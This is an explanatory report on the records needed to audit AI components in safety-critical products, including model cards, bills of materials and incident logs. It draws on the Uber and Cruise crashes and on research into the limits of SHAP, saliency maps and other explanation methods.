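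The auditor can also ask for proof that the supplier created during training. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes several tools that produce it. AIBoMGen signs a list of the data sets, software environment and file hashes while training runs, and AICert ties the training settings, data hashes and finished model to a proof from the hardware. Such a proof makes it hard to swap the data afterwards, but it would not have revealed that the castings were mislabelled.

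### From model cards to bills of materials

Most public documentation of AI models is based on two proposals. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every data set, like an electronic component, should come with a datasheet, which would describe why and how the data was collected. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document about a trained model. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) lists the model card's headings, which include intended use, training data, evaluation data, metrics and caveats. A datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of books used to train language models, revealed copyright problems and duplicates, according to *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023).

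A model card is a developer's summary of a model. The format doesn't require the developer to link statements to evidence. Later formats try to make the content easier to check. An AI bill of materials lists a model's data sets, licences and other components in a form that software can read. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) does something similar for test results. The EU AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems.

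Developers fill in these forms unevenly. On Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, about 40% of models had a non-empty card in July 2022. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% had a card by 2025, with a median length of about 238 words. Erfan and colleagues generated bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. These averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness, but only 19.5% for the part that covers matters such as limitations and evaluation. Only 39% named any data set. *Evaluation Cards* examined some 50,000 published test results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

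Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, so these figures are a poor guide to regulated products. Figures for medical devices are a better guide. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the public summaries of 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by July 2023. The summaries omitted the sample size for 53% of the devices, the number of test sites for 82%, and any comparison of results between patient groups for 91%. Summaries from 2021 onwards more often compared groups, but less often gave the results of a safety assessment. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* found that only three of 14 healthcare products disclosed how people had labelled the data. The regulators may have seen much more than they or the manufacturers published, but a hospital choosing between products would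 not have.

### Complete records, unsafe model

Some evidence supports the objection that better paperwork would not make these models safer. In the bills of materials that Erfan and colleagues generated, the description field was filled in for practically every model, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions had any real content. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes how language models can now write model cards, so a completed form is no longer good evidence that anyone did the work behind it. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) reports that downloads rose somewhat when researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models, but downloads don't measure safety.

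Honest and thorough records can also fail, because they cover only the hazards that someone thought of. AMLAS, like DO-178C, relies on a separate safety process to get the requirements right. Paterson and colleagues describe a team that applied AMLAS to an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer. Once the system was in clinical use, a hazard emerged that nobody had listed. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team had to reopen its hazard analysis.

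Completeness is indeed a bad measure of safety, and a regulator who only counts documents will learn little, but that does not mean auditors can do without them. In the case of the missed crack, every form was complete and the classifier was still unsafe. The inspector could find out why only because the supplier had kept the labelling instructions and the 900 images, and a foundry engineer looked at the images again instead of accepting the labels.

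## Which records are needed to investigate a failure in operation?

The inspector who traced the missed crack could rerun the supplier's model on the housing's X-ray image only because the station had stored the image. Development records describe the model as the supplier delivered it. Investigators also need records from the time of the failure, so engineers have to decide in advance what to store.

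### What to capture

The input image is the most important record for the casting classifier. Because the model is frozen, anyone with the image and the right parameters can recompute the score, but nobody can recover the image from the score. The station should store either the image as the network received it, after any cropping and shrinking, or the original image and the version of the software that prepared it. A hash takes far less space and proves that an image kept elsewhere is the right one, but investigators still need the image itself to look for a crack.

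The output record needs the score, the threshold in force and the final decision. It should also include the hash of the model file, the X-ray settings, any warnings on the screen and what the operator did. Investigators cannot tell from a cracked pump housing alone whether the classifier missed the defect or the operator overrode its rejection of the casting.

The clocks also have to match. The station handles one casting a minute, so if the serial-number scanner's clock runs 90 seconds behind the X-ray unit's, the log will pair each casting with the image of another. A foundry short of disk space might keep only the images of rejected castings, but it would then be deleting the images an investigator needs, because missed cracks are all in accepted castings.

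The classifier processes each image separately. The output of other components, such as those that track moving objects, also depends on earlier inputs, so investigators need the whole input sequence.

### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with an experimental automated driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had developed the system, and a test operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and built a timeline from Uber's data and from video of the operator. The table mentions lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

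| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | – | Operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None | Car is travelling at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | |
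| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | System plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around it is no longer possible; system suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | – | – | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |
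| 0.02 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the system |
| 0 | – | – | Impact at about 39 mph |
| 0.7 after | – | – | Operator brakes |

The system detected the pedestrian in plenty of time but never predicted that she would cross. Each time her classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without those positions, it could not calculate where she was heading, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough for the system to build up a track of her positions, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.

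An explanation of a single output would not have revealed that the software discarded an object's earlier positions when it changed the object's classification. If an engineer had applied an explanation method to the classification at 2.6 seconds, and it had highlighted the bicycle's wheels and frame, the result would have seemed reasonable, since the woman was pushing a bicycle. The symptom appears only in the sequence of classifications, and investigators also needed Uber's account of the design to find the cause.

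The logged speeds show that the delay left the car too little room to stop. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s², but took 1.4 seconds to reach that rate because of a limit on sudden braking. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres from the collision point and needed about 42 metres to stop. At 1.2 seconds, when the system first recognised an emergency, the car had about 22 metres left and needed about 40. Uber had also designed the system to suppress braking for one second in such emergencies, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard if that would only make a collision less severe. The operator got no alert when the suppression began.

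The timeline does not show why the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. In one passage, the NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and in another to the general difficulty of identifying objects. An explanation method might have helped answer this narrower question.

Stored sensor data also let engineers test a correction. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber ran the crash data through software from September 2018, which kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Uber reported that the new version would have identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This is fairly good evidence that better software could have prevented the crash, although it comes from Uber's own simulation. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because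 the new version contained other changes. Rerunning the old software with only the tracking rule changed would have isolated the effect of that change.

### What the driving system did not record

Investigators could not tell from the driving system's log why the operator failed to step in. She told them that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators flag unusual events, but the tablet's log showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes. Video from an inward-facing camera showed her looking down towards the bottom of the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her phone was out of the camera's view, and investigators needed records from outside the car to establish that she had been streaming a television programme.

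*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs usually cover inputs, outputs, times and model versions, while many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible for what, or from poor oversight. The Uber case supports this and also shows that recording people is not enough. The company could have reviewed video of its operators' behaviour before the crash, but the NTSB found that it rarely did.

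Video can also be misleading. In the forward-facing recording, the pedestrian becomes visible about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than it appeared in the recording.

The Volvo's factory-fitted modules provided an independent check on some of Uber's data. They stored 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, and their figures for the car's motion agreed with Uber's. They did not record how Uber's system classified objects, so that part of the timeline comes from Uber's records alone. A slight communication delay also left it unclear whether the planned slowdown had begun before the operator took over.

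### Storage, privacy and tampering

The foundry can afford to store everything. At 8 megabytes an image, 960 castings a day add up to about 2.8 terabytes a year, which fits on a single disk. A test vehicle can produce far more data. Uber's had 11 cameras, which would fill more than 7 terabytes an hour if each produced uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames a second. Engineers can compress the video, or have the vehicle keep only the last few seconds or minutes and save them permanently when something triggers the recorder.

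The choice of what triggers a recorder to save data is therefore a safety decision. The Volvo's restraint system treated a loss of 7 mph within one second as a sudden deceleration, but the car had slowed by only about 2 mph 0.7 seconds after it hit the pedestrian. Uber's driving system reported no faults during the trip. A recorder triggered only by a violent impact or a fault report might have saved nothing. One also triggered by repeated changes in an object's classification would have started saving data seconds before the collision.

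Privacy limits what a company can record about people. The inward-facing camera was very useful to the investigators, but a similar camera at the X-ray station would film an employee's face all day. The foundry could instead log each override under an employee code and keep the list of names separately. It would then know who overrode the classifier, but not whether that person had looked at the image first.

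Whoever owns the log can tamper with it most easily. One defence is for each record to include the hash of the record before it, so that a changed entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next record. The owner could still recompute all the later hashes, so someone outside the company has to hold a copy of a recent one. This protects records only after the system has written them, and it can't reveal an event that the system never logged.

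### When the company holds the evidence

Two later cases concerned access to existing data. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and said that Cruise had shown DMV officials video only up to the first stop. Cruise said that it had shown them the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that employees had tried to play all of it, that a poor internet connection had probably interfered, and that nobody had told the officials about the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the US Department of Justice that it had sent federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging.

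*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a 2019 crash in Florida in which a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed one person and badly injured another. Within minutes, the car had sent data about the collision to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Tesla said during the lawsuit that it could not find the data. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered evidence from the car's computer, and Tesla located the copy on its servers. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

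Longer retention would not have prevented either dispute. A right for investigators to copy the original data directly, soon after a crash, might have.

### What the rules require

European and international rules differ in what they require products to record, for how long and for whom.

| Rule | What the product must record | Retention | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Events relevant to risks, substantial modifications and monitoring | At least six months | Provider and deployer, for logs they control; authorities on a reasoned request to the provider |
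| EU Machinery Regulation, software log | Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after the machine's release | Five years after the upload | For reasoned requests from authorities only |
| EU Machinery Regulation, decision record | Data on the safety-related decisions of self-evolving systems with some autonomy | One year after collection | For reasoned requests from authorities only |
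| UN Regulation 157, original 2020 text | Switching on and off, driver overrides, requests to take over, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and severe failures | No fixed period; new entries replace the oldest when storage is full | Depends on national law |

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. It states the purposes of the log but lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A supplier of a high-risk industrial component therefore has to decide which events are relevant. The July 2026 amendments did not change the wording of Articles 12 and 19, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duty to log applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the Future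 of Life Institute's *Article 12*. A standard could supply the missing detail, and ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, had reached the draft stage by 2025.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. If a supplier kept logs only for the minimum period, an authority investigating an accident three years after a system's launch could read how the supplier had tested the system, but might not be able to read what the system did seven months before the investigation. For a classifier that checks pump housings, six months seems too short, since a crack may take years to cause a failure. The suitable period ought to be longer,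 but the Act does not say how long.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, is more specific. It requires machinery to identify its safety software at any time and to collect evidence of any intervention in that software, legitimate or not. It also requires certain systems to keep records of the "safety related decision-making process" for one year. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring the data that explained the Uber crash, but it covers only systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". A manufacturer could argue that a frozen model is exempt because it does not evolve in use, and the provision on records does not settle the point.

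UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems in cars. A recorder built to its original text would have shown that Uber's system was on and that the operator took over just before impact. It would not have shown the changing classifications, because the required events cover who was driving and what the system did, but not what it detected. Its timestamps would also have been accurate only to within a second, while the last five changes in the Uber timeline before impact took place in less than two seconds.

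The European Trade Union Confederation has complained about the Machinery Regulation's limits on access. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes an imaginary forklift whose AI fails to brake for a colleague, with no record to show the driver or a safety representative why. It objects that the July 2026 amendments took machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable rules for high-risk systems. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Commission has to carry the logging duties over into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028.

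The Machinery Regulation's requirement to keep a record of decisions for one year comes close to an equivalent AI-specific obligation, so Ståhl and Romani go too far when they write that the regulation contains none. But the record would be of little use to the forklift driver in their example, because the manufacturer keeps it only to demonstrate conformity to an authority that asks for it. The provision gives neither the driver nor the safety representative a right to read it.

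## What do explanation methods compute, and do they reveal faulty models?

A decision record shows an AI component's inputs and outputs, but not how one led to the other. Engineers try to fill this gap with explanation methods, which are algorithms that describe a trained model's behaviour. Each method computes something specific, usually narrower than its heat map or score suggests. Several popular methods have also done badly in experiments where researchers planted a fault in a model and checked whether anyone could find it.

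### What each method returns

Suppose the casting classifier gives each X-ray image a score between 0 and 1, and rejects the casting if the score is above 0.6. The table gives examples of what an inspector might learn from each of the main methods. Black-box access only allows querying the model, while white-box access includes its parameters and internal computation.

| Method | Example of a result | Access | What else affects the result |
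|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Crack +0.5, brightness +0.3 | Black-box | The baseline, meaning the image or images used for comparison |
| LIME | A weight for each region of the image | Black-box | Which altered copies of the image the program happens to make |
| Grad-CAM | A heat map over the image | White-box | Which layer of the network it uses |
| Counterfactual | "It would have passed if the crack were 1 mm shorter" | Usually black-box | How the program measures the size of a change, and what it may change |
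| TCAV | "Pores raise the score in 80% of rejected castings" | White-box | Which concepts the user supplies |
| Mechanistic interpretability | "These neurons respond to dark lines, and without them the classifier misses cracks" | White-box | Which parts of the network researchers have examined |

LIME makes many copies of the image, each with randomly chosen regions blanked out, and records the classifier's score for each copy. It then fits a linear formula to the scores, giving more weight to copies most like the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Researchers call the formula a local surrogate because it approximates the network only for images similar to this one. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, give LIME their lowest rating for stability because different random copies can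 produce different coefficients.

Heat maps, also called saliency maps, come in several kinds. The simplest uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed very slightly. Grad-CAM uses larger patterns, detected by the last convolutional layer of an image network. This layer produces a stack of small grids, each recording how strongly it responds to some pattern at each position. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its effect on the "cracked" score, adds the grids together, keeps the positive values and enlarges the result to the image's size. In ResNet-50, a common network, the grids normally have only 7 by 7 cells, so the map can show roughly where a hairline crack is but can't trace it.

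A counterfactual program searches for the smallest change to the input that would turn a rejection into an acceptance. This can be useful for a model that works from a few measurements. But for an image, the smallest change may be a faint speckle across thousands of pixels, which means nothing to a foundry engineer. Some of these programs also start from a random point, so they can return a different answer each time.

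A heat map can mark a region without showing whether its shape, texture or brightness mattered. Fresz and colleagues explain that researchers developed concept-based methods to address this ambiguity. With TCAV, the user supplies example images of a concept, such as pores. The program finds the direction in the network's internal values that separates these examples from random images, then measures how often a small step in that direction raises the "cracked" score.

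Researchers in mechanistic interpretability break a network down into its exact calculations and link groups of neurons, called circuits, to particular behaviours. In a classifier that detects cracks, they might find neurons that respond to thin dark lines, follow their connections to the output, and switch them off to see whether the classifier starts to miss cracks. Switching them off provides strong evidence about that circuit, because researchers change the network and observe the effect, but it reveals little about the rest of the network, which may contain other routes to the same decision.

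### Shapley values for one casting

Many people use SHAP. The experts whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed said that practitioners often choose it because it is open-source and easy to use, although the experts doubted its reliability. SHAP applies a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members. It treats the features as the team members and the score as the winnings.

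Suppose the rejected image differs from a reference image in two features: it contains a crack pattern and is brighter. The reference image shows a sound casting at normal brightness. An engineer edits the images to get all four combinations of these features and runs each through the classifier. Let *v*(S) be the score when the features in the set S come from the rejected image and the others come from the reference.

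- *v*(none) = 0.1
- *v*(crack) = 0.5
- *v*(brightness) = 0.3
- *v*(both) = 0.9

Adding the crack to the reference image raises the score by 0.4, but adding it to the brightened reference raises the score by 0.6. Shapley's solution is to average a feature's contribution over every order in which someone could add the features. For *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S) ]

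The sum covers every set S that leaves out feature *i*, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. With two features, it is always ½:

φ(crack) = ½(0.5 − 0.1) + ½(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5

φ(brightness) = ½(0.3 − 0.1) + ½(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.3

The two values add up to 0.8, the difference between the scores of the rejected image (0.9) and the reference (0.1). Exact Shapley values always add up to this difference. Computing them takes only four scores here, but an image divided into 20 regions has more than a million combinations, so SHAP software normally estimates the values from a sample of them.

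### What the 0.3 means

An inspector can conclude that, compared with this reference, the image's brightness raised the score by 0.3 on average over the two orders. The classifier must therefore respond to brightness, because at least two images that differed only in brightness got different scores. Even this conclusion depends on the version of SHAP. Some versions fill in the missing features with values that usually accompany the known ones. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which such versions gave large SHAP values to completely irrelevant features.

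A brighter image may show the crack more clearly, so the 0.3 is not evidence of a fault. It also doesn't mean that brightening the image further would raise the score, or that brightness matters as much for other castings.

The Shapley values also don't show whether the classifier would have caught this crack at normal brightness. It would have missed it, because *v*(crack) is 0.5, below the threshold of 0.6. A second classifier whose four scores are 0.1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9 has the same Shapley values, 0.5 for the crack and 0.3 for brightness, but it would reject the cracked casting at normal brightness. An inspector could tell the two classifiers apart from the four scores, but not from the Shapley values alone.

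The values also depend on the baseline, or reference image. The next table shows values for the first classifier and the same rejected casting, with only the baseline changed.

| Reference image | Score of the reference | Crack | Brightness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, normal brightness | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Sound, as bright as the rejected image | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Same crack, normal brightness | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

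Brightness gets zero in the second row because the two images are equally bright, not because the classifier ignores brightness. All the rows are correct, but each makes a different comparison. In practice, SHAP often averages over many training images, so brightness could get a different value if the supplier had collected darker ones. An inspector therefore needs to know the baseline before interpreting the values.

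### Does the explanation depend on the model?

A heat map centred on a crack looks convincing partly because people already know that cracks matter. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a simple test of whether such a map depends on the model. They replaced the learned parameters of trained image networks with random ones, starting at the output and working back through the layers, and redrew the map at each stage. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so its map should look quite different from the original.

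The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised parts of the network. But the maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, stayed almost the same however much was randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. Guided backpropagation might therefore outline a crack neatly even if the casting classifier were untrained.

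The results for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the image, were less clear. When the researchers accounted for whether each pixel raised or lowered the score, the ranking of pixels almost immediately stopped correlating with the original ranking. But a person could still make out the bird in the map after several stages. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels and again found that some maps looked plausible when the network had learned nothing useful.

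Later studies narrowed these findings. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) redesigned the task so that each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation then passed, so its earlier result depended partly on the choice of images. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified, including one version of SHAP, do respond to randomised parameters. Developers still use the test on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). However, passing shows only that a method's maps depend on the network's parameters, and the maps may still misrepresent what the network does.

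### Why explanations disagree

Two methods can also explain the same output in conflicting ways. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict.

The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. For photographs, agreement depended on how the methods divided the image. LIME and a version of SHAP ranked larger regions similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, ranked individual pixels with a correlation of 0.001.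 When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, the practitioners used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted they didn't know what to do in 86% of their responses.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the input image, while SHAP measures the difference from a baseline. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would make reports more consistent, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, since two methods can share the same error.

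Explanations from a single method can also change when developers retrain the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proved that this is partly unavoidable when two features carry much the same information. Suppose a classifier uses measurements that include each crack's length and area, which usually rise together. Two training runs could produce equally accurate models, one relying mainly on length and the other mainly on area. A faithful ranking has to put length first for one model and area first for the other, so it changes with retraining. No method can rank every feature without ties and be both faithful to each model and stable across training runs.

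Caraker and colleagues found instability of this kind in 68% of 77 public data sets. They propose averaging the SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the features are interchangeable. The average describes the training procedure rather than any single model, so it is of limited use to an inspector who wants to know what the frozen classifier at the X-ray station relies on. A faithful ranking can exist for that model, but it may not hold for the next version, even if the supplier trains that version on the same images.

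### What an attribution cannot reveal

The inspector may not be able to answer their question from an attribution, even if it was computed correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues proved this for every method with two properties, both of which SHAP and integrated gradients have. The first is that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. The second is that when a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own effect.

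Suppose two classifiers use only one feature, brightness. Both give a certain image a score of 0.6, and both average 0.3 over the baseline images. Brightness must get an attribution of 0.3 in both cases, because the attributions have to sum to the difference between the score and the baseline average. But brightening the image slightly might raise one classifier's score and lower the other's. The attribution depends on each classifier's scores on all the baseline images, many of which may be nothing like this one. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, for almost any behaviour near the image and any attribution, some moderately flexible model has both.

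Therefore, no rule based only on such attributions can reliably determine whether a model responds to small changes in a feature. If a rule guarantees at least a 70% chance of flagging any model that responds, it can guarantee at most a 30% chance of clearing one that does not, which is no better than flagging 70% of models at random.

This result describes the worst case, and the methods may work better on real networks. To test this, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of measurements, but every method was close to guessing on images. The results for integrated gradients also depended on the choice of baseline, and the researchers saw no way to know in advance which baseline would work.

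Sovrano and colleagues view SHAP very differently. They give exact SHAP values five out of five for including the features that influence an output and leaving out those that do not, and give LIME two. But these ratings are their own judgements of the literature, and they produced them by revising a first draft by ChatGPT. The experiments are better evidence for an inspector who wants to know how a model will respond to a change.

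Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extend these doubts to other methods. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the functions the model could plausibly be computing. By this standard, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, roughly one without jumps or sharp corners. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Günther and colleagues also derive conditions under which explanations become informative. In effect, an inspector learns more from an explanation if they already know something about the model, such as how sharply its score can change between similar images.

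Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach: querying the model many times. To find out whether brightness affects the casting classifier, an engineer could take 1,000 X-ray images, make 20 copies of each at slightly different brightness, and count how many decisions change. At 100 images a second, the 20,000 queries would take less than four minutes. The engineer still has to know which feature to vary, and the number of queries rises steeply when many features have to be varied together.

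### Finding a fault that nobody suspects

Explanations would be most valuable if they could reveal a fault that nobody had thought to test for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether they can by planting faults in networks, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, they added a misleading signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

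The heat maps highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and chose images that contained it. On the hand X-rays, the similarity between the map and the tag's true position ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across the four methods, where 1 is a perfect match. But maps for normal networks, which did not rely on the tag, also highlighted it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

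Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw either SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images with the most influence on the output, or no explanation. The researchers warned only half of the participants about possible misleading signals.

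Among people without the warning, the median rating for faulty classifiers was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 with none. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores gave normal classifiers a median rating of 4, so these explanations seem to have provided some useful information. They made people warier of the faulty classifiers, but not enough to reject them. Only people who had the warning and saw TCAV scores rejected them, with a median rating of 2.

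Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations might contain evidence that people cannot see. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks, and a separate program to tell from an explanation which kind of network had produced it. On simple images of shapes, the program was right 71% to 89% of the time for networks left out of its training, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that explanations can contain information about a fault, but it doesn't give an inspector a working tool, because the program was trained on 70 networks with exactly that fault and an inspector doesn't know the fault in advance.

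### Can people read the explanations?

Even a faithful explanation is useless if people misunderstand it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated this problem from the accuracy of explanation methods by using a simulated AI, which sorted curves into two classes according to whether a short stretch contained a peak or a dip. The 200 participants saw each curve with the important stretch highlighted. For some participants, the researchers shifted the highlighting sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decisions for 20 new curves.

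| Share of the highlighting in the right place | Correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Performance fell nearly to chance once 30% of the highlighting was in the wrong place. The difference in performance between 100% and 85% correct highlighting was too uncertain to support a conclusion. Even with perfect highlighting, some participants predicted well while others did no better than chance, and only 14 of 51 could describe the pattern the AI used. If the result carries over to X-ray images, a heat map displaced by a third of a crack's length could be almost useless. An engineer who knows what cracks look like would probably do better than these participants, whose task was deliberately unfamiliar.

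A poor explanation can also be worse than none. In experiments that included a biased classifier of wolves and huskies, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a model's answers. People also may not be able to tell whether an explanation is helping them. In the study by Baer and colleagues, participants' ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the highlighting was fully correct. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people noticed fewer of a language model's errors when its explanations were more convincing. Even accurate explanations can mislead. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) found that people agreed more often with a discriminatory model after seeing more explanatory detail.

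### When explanations have exposed a shortcut

In other cases, explanations have clearly shown that a model was relying on the wrong thing. In the best-known example, from 2016, researchers used LIME to show that a network recognised wolves by the snow in the background. More recently, *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to an emotion classifier's training recordings, and the classifier learned to rely on them. The explanations located the coughs with an average score of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one happy recording, the explanation of a classifier trained on the original data instead highlighted the word "great", although it also gave the cough a little weight.

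Snow and coughs are easy for people to notice, and each occupies a definite part of the input. The same is true of the stamped mould number that the casting classifier learned to reject. A heat map centred on the stamp would look wrong to any foundry engineer who examined a stamped casting. The mislabelled castings with thick walls are a harder case, because the classifier accepted them and a heat map that left the faint crack unmarked would look much like the map for a sound casting.

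A suspicious heat map is only a reason to test further, because the maps for normal networks also highlighted the hospital tag. The engineer can paint over the stamp in a few hundred images and count how many rejections turn into acceptances. If hardly any do, the classifier is probably not relying on the stamp.

In research on fluid flow, an explanation can also be checked by its consequences. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, describe a project that used SHAP to identify the most important structures in a turbulent flow, then trained a control system to act on them, which was very effective at reducing drag. They nonetheless warn that explanations can be illusory and need rigorous validation. Here engineers can judge the control system by measuring the drag, without trusting the SHAP values that helped them design it.

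## Do explanation methods supply the evidence that safety standards ask for?

The supplier's safety engineer has to explain how a crack could be missed, how often that could happen, and whether the list of possible causes is complete. Road-vehicle standards call for the same kind of evidence about AI components. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, describes a chain of events in which some condition triggers a weakness in an AI component, the component makes an error, and the error spreads through the system. SHAP returns a ranked list of features, and Grad-CAM returns a heat map. Neither output contains a chain of events, an upper limit on the error rate, or any sign of which causes are missing.

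Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, call this mismatch the evidence-type gap, meaning the difference between the evidence a stage of development requires and what a method's output can contain, however well engineers implement it. Their argument depends on a distinction drawn by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

### Pearl's three levels of causal question

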